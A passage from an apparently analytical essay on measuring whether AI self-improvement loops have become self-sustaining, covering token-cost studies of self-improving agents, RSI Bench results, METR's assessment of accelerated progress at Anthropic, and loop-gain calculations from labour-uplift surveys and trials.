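If each round of improvement needs more resources than the last, a loop on a fixed budget can slow down even while its agents get better. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured resource use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Agents worked through a series of programming tasks, and each task was scored before the agent could learn from it. Three elaborate self-improvement methods used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks. Between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of those improvement tokens went to verification, which compared old and new versions on earlier tasks. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest existing versions and 182 million on the 89 tasks.

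In a much simpler method, the agent revised a short note about its failures after every four tasks and used the new note without testing it. This method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the three elaborate methods while using 65.6 to 71.0 per cent fewer tokens in total. It is safer to say that it matched them, since in one setting its lead over the next best method was a single task out of 89.

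Selection noise helps explain why verification takes so much testing. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many test tasks. If improvements become smaller as the easy ones run out, each one takes far more testing to confirm, so research gets harder even if the agent is as good as ever at thinking up improvements. The note-keeping agent skips this testing, probably because a bad note does little damage. A bad change to a new model's training run would be far more expensive, so companies can't skip verification so easily.

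*The RSI Tax* measures how well agents perform tasks, not how well they improve agents, so it doesn't test for feedback. It does show that comparisons between improvers should count verification toward the budget.

### Beyond the agent's code

The Self-Rewriting experiment comes closer to the full research loop because a model edited its own weights, the numbers that training normally sets. According to Huxiu, a model with 27 billion parameters gained 6.6 points on unseen mathematics problems and improved for eight rounds in a row. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7 to 70 per cent. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

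Eight successive gains show that the edits accumulate, but they would also accumulate in a subcritical loop, where each round adds less than the one before. To test whether the model had become a better editor, one would have to have the original model make the eighth edit and compare the results. The smaller models' failure is at least consistent with feedback, since it suggests that a more capable model makes better changes to itself.

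RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, tests how well agents do the kinds of research that go into a new model. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to making models run faster. Each task gives the agent a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. A hidden test then measures how far the agent has closed the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. If the baseline solves 11 per cent of problems and the agent's version solves 74 per cent, the agent has closed 71 per cent of the gap to 100 per cent. Each of 13 models attempted every task three times. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4 per cent. On pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent.

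Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but their results support a narrower claim, that agents are still weak at much of this work. Whether a loop crosses the threshold depends on how much faster research goes when capability rises, not on how close agents are to a perfect score, so a loop with agents at 90 per cent could be subcritical, and one with agents at 30 per cent could be supercritical if their successors did much better. A perfect score may also be impossible. On some tasks it requires zero loss, meaning no prediction errors, and no model can predict every next word of new text. If the pre-training tasks use that standard, 6.2 per cent understates what the agents achieved.

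The benchmark is more informative when used to compare successive models. GPT-6 Astra closed 24.9 per cent of the gap, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, closed 19 per cent more than that. Both started from the same baselines with the same limits on chips and time, so the newer model seems better at making improvements. But the comparison can't show how much of its extra skill came from the older model's work and how much from OpenAI's staff and chips. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's own index of research ability, which 赵志民 says rose from 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 57.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

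### A fair contest between improvers

Srikanth and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, which they call the ignition test. They started with the agent that AIDE² had accepted at step 47. In three runs, that agent rewrote its own code, and in three others, Weco's engineered agent rewrote it. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 for the self-rewriting runs and 0.782 for the others. The self-rewriting runs came close to their final level in about 20 steps and the others in about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

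More runs would help, but two problems would remain. Both averages are within half a point of the 0.778 that the eight-day run reached, which hints at a ceiling that would hide any difference between the improvers. The test also compared the self-improved agent with an engineered one and not with the original agent, so the results can't show whether the loop produced a better improver. A tie would be good evidence that it did if the original agent would have done much worse than both, but if the original would have done just as well, there was no feedback.

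A decisive experiment would save an early and a late version of the agent and have each improve the same starting code. Both would use the same underlying model and the same total budget, including verification. The experimenter would repeat the runs and score each run's final agent once, on hidden tasks not used for selection and hard enough to leave room for progress. If the late version produced larger gains, the loop would have made it better at making improvements.

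That alone wouldn't show that the loop was supercritical, because the remaining improvements may have become harder to find. To measure this, both versions should also try to improve the late version's code. The gains in this invented example are on a logarithmic scale of capability.

| | Gain when improving the early code | Gain when improving the late code |
|---|---|---|
| Early version as improver | 10 | 6 |
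| Late version as improver | 14 | 8.4 |

The late version gains 40 per cent more than the early one from the same start, so there is clear feedback. But either version gains 40 per cent less from the late code than from the early code. In the actual loop, the early version works on early code and gains 10, and the late version works on late code and gains 8.4. The loop is slowing down even though its agents have become much better improvers. In Burtsev's model, if the two effects multiply and the delay is negligible, the reproduction number is

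R_AI = ln(1.4) / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.66

To reach the threshold, the late version would have to gain 67 per cent more than the early one from the same start.

The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. In the three repeated runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, the standard deviation was about 9 per cent of the average gain. At that level, about four runs of each of the four combinations would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference between two of them, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If the standard deviation were 30 per cent of the average gain, each combination would need about 35 runs, or 140 in total. At $22,000 a run, that would cost about $3 million, which is too much for most university groups but a small expense for a leading AI company.

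## Whether faster progress at AI companies shows a crossing

A company can't rerun its whole research loop from the same starting point, as an experimenter can with an agent, so evidence about the full loop comes mostly from whether new models improve faster than earlier ones did. The most detailed evidence of this kind is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI, but this could happen whether or not the loop had become self-sustaining.

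### What METR saw at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team training metrics, staffing data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. The team did not ask to try the models. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

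Anthropic also disclosed when each model became available to most of its staff. This date is more useful than the public release date for studying feedback, because staff can start using a model to help develop its successor long before customers get access. With these dates, models that Anthropic never released can also be placed on the same timeline.

METR compared the slope of Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, before and after October 2025. In the main analysis, the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which determines how much extra capability it takes to solve a few more hard tasks. Under the alternative assumptions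 METR tried, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When the analysis included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

On the benchmark scores alone, the acceleration could be almost nothing or nearly threefold. Most of the team estimated that progress on tasks with clear specifications was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised them. Their estimate also drew on non-public evidence. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a similar figure of 1.97, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

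Even less of the evidence about the cause is public. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

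Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can therefore check part of the case that progress sped up, but very little of the case that AI was responsible.

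### A jump, a steeper slope or both

If Mythos Preview was simply a larger model than its predecessors, it could have raised Anthropic's scores once without changing the pace of later progress. A one-time rise would be weak evidence of feedback.

A one-off jump and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart at first. The later AECI trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier one of about 15. If the slope steepens by 14 points a year from October 2025, scores will be 10.5 points above the old trend after nine months. If the slope stays the same but one new model family adds 10 points after six months, scores will be 10 points above it. The two cases differ by only half a point at nine months, but by 11 points at 18 months.

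The newest models therefore matter most, and many of them are unreleased. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum user notes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. These internal models probably come from the same training runs as the public ones, so their scores would not be independent evidence about the trend.

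With Claude's help, dprkay also refitted METR's published graph, allowing a jump and a change of slope together.

| Reading of the scores | Later slope, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Steeper slope from October 2025, no jump (METR) | 1.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included (METR) | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos plus a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same, with the slope changing ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview (dprkay) | 1.69 |
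| Jump at Mythos only, public models | about 1 |

The ten-week delay accounts for the time researchers need to learn to use a new model and the time their work takes to reach the next one. It is probably too short for improvements to pretraining, which dprkay guesses take three to six months to show up.

The acceleration remains when the Mythos models are left out. The remaining models, mostly from the smaller Opus line, improve by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. This difference can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. One possible explanation is that Anthropic trains new Opus models on Mythos outputs, which would help them catch up without making the best models improve any faster.

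A jump combined with a moderately steeper slope seems the most plausible reading, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about training compute. If compute stayed on trend, it is unclear why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out at about the same time. As dprkay suggests, the Opus models may have used less compute than the trend predicts, in which case part of the jump would be a return to trend.

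Tuning to the benchmarks could also explain the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal tests, which would inflate its own scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones. However, tuning that adds the same number of points to every model doesn't change the slope, so the tuning would have to be getting stronger to cause the break. The break also appears in the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, so tuning to the internal tests is unlikely to explain all of it, though tuning to public benchmarks remains possible.

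The index could also hide an acceleration. Benchmark developers respond to the latest models, and dprkay suspects that this tends to straighten the curve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Other companies, other records

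OpenAI's models went through a similar change a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that the industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI produced that acceleration when it introduced reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The second could have happened because Anthropic adopted the same technique later.

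This would explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since OpenAI's acceleration happened during METR's baseline period and raises the earlier slope. The explanation also fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is less convincing for October 2026, when METR thought AI had become the main cause, but METR's reasons are redacted. A one-off change in technique should leave Anthropic on a new straight line, as it left OpenAI. If the slope steepens again without another new technique, the explanation will look much weaker.

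In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. This is the mildest claim made under this name, and it can be true while progress stays steady, because AI assistance may be making up for harder research or slower growth in other inputs. A faster release schedule isn't evidence of faster progress, since a company can release models twice as often with half the improvement in each.

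Public records avoid the problem of redaction, and anyone can recheck them. In an August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Of these, only the algorithms are likely to improve AI directly, and companies keep many of them secret. The number of software flaws discovered can also rise simply because more people are using a capable model. An acceleration in all three fields would therefore be good evidence that AI helps research, but much weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

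Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is in real research. He compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

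Like the low scores on RSI Bench, these figures alone don't show that a loop is subcritical. Naam's other, more relevant finding is that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. If the gap is similar at Anthropic, a doubling of the AECI slope overstates how much faster its models are becoming useful to researchers. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, and he calls the company's redactions irresponsible.

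### How a subcritical loop can double the pace

Even if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the loop can still be subcritical, because feedback amplifies growth from outside input.

Let n be the growth rate of outside input and b the return to research, so that without feedback algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate b · n. With feedback, each one per cent rise in efficiency also adds q · c per cent to research effort, through better AI. The growth rate of efficiency, g, is then

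g = b · (n + q · c · g)

Since b · q · c is the loop gain G, solving for g gives

g = b · n / (1 − G)

Feedback therefore multiplies steady growth by 1/(1 − G), just as a subcritical reactor multiplies the neutrons from a steady source.

For example, let b be 1 and let outside input grow by 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Without feedback, efficiency also grows by 50 per cent a year. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, G is 0.5 and efficiency growth settles at 100 per cent a year. Half of the growth in effort then comes from outside input and half from the loop. AI has doubled the growth rate, but progress would slow down if people stopped adding staff and chips.

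| Loop gain G | Steady growth, as a multiple of growth without feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | never settles |

Cotra points out that naively extrapolating from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. With a constant gain of 0.5, it would not compound, because progress would settle at the doubled pace.

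However, METR's doubling refers to overall capability, which comes partly from training compute. If compute did not speed up, algorithms must have improved at more than twice the old rate. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.6 to 0.67. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the extra algorithmic progress and the causes simply add up, AI alone multiplied the old rate by 2.2 to 2.6, and the gain is about 0.55 to 0.62.

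These figures are hard to reconcile with *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which was published six weeks before METR's assessment and argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means loop gain, G is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback speeds up steady progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. That matches METR's lowest estimate but not its central one. Either the gain implied by Naam's argument is too low for Anthropic, or METR has overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, or AI gave research a one-off boost that won't last.

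### When growth has not settled

The multiplier is valid only if the elasticities are constant and growth has reached its steady rate. Neither is likely at Anthropic, because AI assistance has changed quickly and a year may be too short for growth to settle.

If growth is still rising towards its steady rate, the multiplier underestimates the loop gain. At a gain of exactly 1, feedback cancels the growing difficulty of research, and the pace of progress rises in proportion to what outside input contributes. So if the feedback began recently and started from nothing, the loop is subcritical only if the pace has risen by a smaller factor than that contribution has. Let s be the speed-up so far, and H the growth in the contribution of outside input since the feedback began. If progress was steady beforehand and there is no delay, Burtsev's equation gives

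G = (1 − 1/s) / (1 − 1/H)

As H becomes large, this approaches the steady-state result.

Kwa (2026) cites a formula that gives a rough value for H. In it, research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If compute triples in a year, research speed rises by a factor of 1.6. If staff numbers also grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3, H is between 2 and 3 after one year. A speed-up of exactly 2 would then imply a loop gain of 0.75 to 0.98, which is below the threshold but much closer to it than 0.5. With the speed-up in algorithms of 2.2 to 2.6, the gain is between 0.8 and 1.2. METR's central findings are therefore compatible with a loop above or below the threshold.

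A delay between better AI and faster research would raise these estimates, because the feedback would have had less time to produce the speed-up. A one-off boost would lower them. Suppose a new coding tool immediately doubles the pace of research and no feedback follows. If research at the old pace gets 2.7 times as hard each year, progress falls to 1.23 times the old pace after one year and 1.07 times after two. An observer who measured progress right after the tool arrived would see a doubling even though the loop had no gain.

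Much of the acceleration at Anthropic could be a one-time gain from researchers adopting coding agents. Later gains would have to come from better agents or new uses for them.

### Why a few scores can't reveal the curve

A subcritical loop with steadily growing outside input should settle at a faster, steady pace, while a supercritical one should keep speeding up. If the index is proportional to the logarithm of capability, a steady pace appears as a straight line, and further acceleration bends the line upward.

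METR's main analysis fits one straight line before October 2025 and another after it, so it can't show whether the slope has kept rising since. dprkay suspects it has, with progress at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and closer to twice by the autumn. The published scores are probably too few and too noisy to test this.

Suppose a company has ten models spread evenly over a year, each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, and the analyst fits a smooth curve. The standard error of the average slope is about 2 points a year. The standard error of the change in slope between the start and end of the year is about 14 points a year, because that change depends on small departures from a straight line. If the slope doubled from 20 to 40 points a year, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would detect the change only about 30 per cent of the time. To detect it 80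 per cent of the time, the company would need more than 50 models in that year. Several versions from one training run don't count as separate models if they share the same errors.

If an analyst chooses the date where the line breaks after seeing the scores, the evidence for a break will look stronger than it is unless the test accounts for that choice. One way to account for it is to generate surrogate records with no break, as in the tests for slow recovery, and search each one for its best break date before counting false alarms.

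It is fairer to compare curves by how well they predict future scores. In the earlier example, the predictions from the jump and the steeper slope would be 11 points apart by April 2027. A company could publish both predictions in advance and compare them with the next models' scores. But a single straight line and a gentle upward bend would take longer to tell apart, and a new technique could make both predictions wrong.

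Combining data from several companies can also make progress appear to accelerate when no company is accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If one company initially has 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 per cent and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-, 6.6- and 8.2-fold, although neither company's growth rate changes. The industry's best capability score can also appear to accelerate when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

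### Holding the inputs fixed

The clearest test is whether progress keeps speeding up after outside input stops growing. The table starts with a loop running at twice its old pace. Its figures are calculated with no delay, constant elasticities, and research that would get 2.7 times as hard each year if progress continued at the old pace.

| Loop gain G | Pace after half a year, old pace = 1 | After one year | After two years |
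|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 10.0 |

Even this test would take time. Suppose an index measures algorithmic efficiency alone and used to rise by 15 points a year. Six months after people stop adding staff and chips, a loop with a gain of 0.8 will have added 14 points and one with a gain of 1.2 will have added 17. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, an observer could easily confuse the two loops. After a year the totals are 25 and 38, and an observer could tell them apart with even a few noisy scores. If the generation time were half a year, the difference would take longer to appear.

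Even a company that keeps growing can get partial evidence of a crossing by recording staff, experimental compute and training compute separately and checking whether progress speeds up more than those inputs explain. Anthropic showed METR much of this information. The public would need the same figures to repeat the calculation.

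## Measuring how much each gain in capability speeds research

Freezing a company's inputs and waiting would reveal its loop gain slowly, so an observer could instead measure the three factors that make up the gain: the return to research, the response of capability to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the first two, calculated how large the third would have to be for the loop to sustain itself, and concluded that it was probably smaller than that. In a note for METR, two economists who worked on the paper call this calibration "very loose".

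### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

For the second factor, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. Each 2.7-fold increase in computing power (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm) goes with about 6.5 more points. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as the same proportional gain in computing power, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.

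The loop gain therefore exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Put another way, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points of capability but, with a return of 1, also makes further progress three times as hard, so the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points at least triple research effort.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown any uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in 2026. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

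The two percentages are on slightly different scales, since 1/6.5 is a logarithmic change that compounds to almost 17 per cent. On the logarithmic scale the observed response is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087, so

G = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

Even this figure is probably too high for a fourfold uplift. The staff were describing Mythos Preview, which scored well above Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.8 scored only one point above Opus 4.7. If Mythos Preview was 20 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold uplift implies a response of 7 per cent per point.

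### How easily the verdict changes

Other defensible inputs put the loop on either side of the threshold.

| Change to the calibration | Rise in effort per ECI point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.56 |
| Return to research halved | 9% | 0.28 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 |
| Response grew steadily from zero (value at the end) | 19% | 1.13 |
| Uplift rises from 4 to 12 over 7 points | 17% | 1.02 |
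| Uplift rises from 4 to 12 over 17 points | 7% | 0.42 |

The return to research would be half as large if effort had grown ninefold a year instead of threefold. The loop would then need about 30 per cent more effort per point. Effort may well be growing faster than the growth in staff and chips suggests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But that share could still be small if it started out tiny, and Cunningham and colleagues had no data on how much companies spend on such agents.

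Estimates of efficiency growth vary just as much. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The tenfold figure alone would lift the loop above the threshold, but it doesn't fit the rest of the calibration. The computing power used for training has grown about 4.5-fold a year, which should add 10 ECI points a year. Tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 more, for a total of 25, but Anthropic's index was rising by only about 15 points a year before the recent acceleration. Threefold growth in efficiency would give a total of 17, which is much closer.

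An earlier estimate, from Forethought in March 2025, was more favourable to self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought reviewed evidence that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months, while the cost of running them halved every 3.6 months. The first figure left out improvements made after the main training run, and the second included cheaper hardware, so Forethought settled on a doubling every 6 months, or fourfold growth a year. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than the number of human researchers was growing, which means a return above 1. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be 1.26. The 95 per cent interval for the 8-month estimate was already wide, running from 5 to 14 months. With effort tripling, those limits correspond to returns of 1.5 and 0.54.

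The second factor could be lower than estimated, especially if the supply of chips stops growing. In the estimates above, algorithmic progress is faster for large models than for small ones, so some improvements may help only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Once efficiency exceeds computing power, better algorithms add nothing until more chips arrive, and the loop gain falls to zero. They also suggest a less worrying explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips.

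The threshold also applies to the response to the next point of capability, not to the average response. If the response grew steadily from zero over the 16 points, it would now be twice its average and above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now speak informally of a 12-fold uplift from internal models. The fourfold figure dates from March 2026, about seven months earlier, and Anthropic's index probably rose by about 17 points in between. An increase from fourfold to 12-fold would put the loop above the threshold if it took fewer than about 7 points. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as the ECI, the response was about 7 per cent per point, so this rough check of the newest self-reports gives no sign that the response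 has grown.

### Why faster tasks are not more research

All these figures equate uplift with research effort. A researcher who finishes a task four times as fast does four times as much research only if the task is worth doing, all the other work speeds up too, and there are enough chips to test the results.

People do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, including work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. For example, a researcher can now spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even if the project barely needs it.

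Coding is only part of research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the value of their work is proportional to the square root of the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code would then make a researcher 2.8 times as productive if nothing else sped up.

Finally, research effort depends on chips for experiments as well as on labour. In the formula that Kwa cites, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so a fourfold labour uplift multiplies research effort by only 2.1. The next table applies this correction to three estimates of labour uplift, again assuming that there was no uplift at first and that it grew over 16 points.

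| Estimate of labour uplift | Uplift | Effort multiplied by | Rise per ECI point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff poll | 4 | 2.1 | 4.9% | 0.31 |
| Kwa, from merged code | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.2% | 0.20 |
| Redwood Research, on well-informed staff | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.4% | 0.09 |

The last row reflects Redwood Research's impression that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

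Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response without uplift. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. By an older estimate, a one-point rise in the ECI has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the budget share gives the response of research effort, so the share would have to be at least 51 per cent for the loop to reach the threshold. At a share of 10 per cent, the loop gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2. Companies don't publish this share, and the method misses any ability that a larger number of weaker AI researchers couldn't match.

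### From doubled progress back to labour

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, asking how much AI must have multiplied the researchers' labour if METR is right that it doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

1. With no speed-up in training computing power, algorithms must now improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
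2. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so that research speed is proportional to the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 then takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI assistance has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

The third step may need a much larger correction. Suppose algorithms used to triple in efficiency each year and have improved at twice that rate for six months. They are now 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been at the old rate. With a return to research of 1, keeping up the pace requires effort to grow by another factor of 1.7 and labour by another factor of 3, so the required uplift rises from 4 to 12. If algorithms had improved at three times the old rate, the required uplift would be 81, far above anything Anthropic's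 staff have reported. A sustained speed-up of 3 is therefore hard to believe unless research gets harder more slowly than the calibration assumes or labour matters more than computing power.

The first step depends heavily on METR's estimate, which could plausibly have been 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. If algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, an acceleration of 1.3 requires a labour uplift of 2.6 before the third step, and an acceleration of 3 requires one of 25.

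Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff. The match is only modest support, because the estimate of 10 could easily have been several times higher or lower and staff may be overstating their gains. The argument also depends on the assumption that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it isn't independent evidence of that.

### Surveys, code and trials

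METR's survey shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the questions. Two of its questions about value should have produced nearly the same answer, but their medians differed noticeably. Using an uplift of 2 instead of 1.4 doubles the estimated response per point.

The sample was also far from random. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its own network. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate their gains. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

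Repeating a survey would help even if everyone exaggerates. If people always report twice their real uplift, the exaggeration cancels when an analyst divides one year's figure by the other's. METR's respondents put the value of their AI uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If capability rose by 15 points in between, that value rose by 2.9 per cent per point, before any correction for chips. However, respondents gave both answers in 2026 and may have misremembered how much an older model helped them.

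Kwa's estimate uses code records, which don't depend on memory. It also changes little with how easily coding can replace other research work. If coding replaces other work poorly, researchers cut coding to 17 per cent of their time, and AI must have made it 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If coding replaces other work easily, they spend 95 per cent of their time on it, and AI needs to have made it only 4.2 times as fast. The overall uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

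The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in code is only a 4.4-fold increase in functionality, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the modelling.

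Anthropic's quarterly figures give a better idea of how research speed has recently responded to gains in capability. Merged code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's square-root rule, this means productivity rose 1.8-fold in half a year. If capability rose by 14 or 15 points in that time, each point raised productivity by about 4 per cent, or closer to 2 per cent after the correction for chips. This is well below the threshold, though it leaves out any help AI gives with ideas, writing and analysis.

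Randomised trials avoid self-reports but have run into other problems. METR's first trial, in early 2025, randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each of their planned tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers refused to take part. Some participants ran several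 agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

Selection had already affected the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they kept back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to adjust for this kind of selection in the follow-up. It found a speed-up of about 20 per cent, even with assumptions chosen to favour large gains. It could adjust only for tasks and developers like those in the data, so it can't rule out much larger gains on the tasks developers withheld.

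The trials are good evidence that people misjudge how much they gain from AI, but weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, where researchers have stronger models and do different work. The trials also compare working with AI to working without it, whereas the third factor in the loop gain is the effect of somewhat better AI.

### Whether chips limit research

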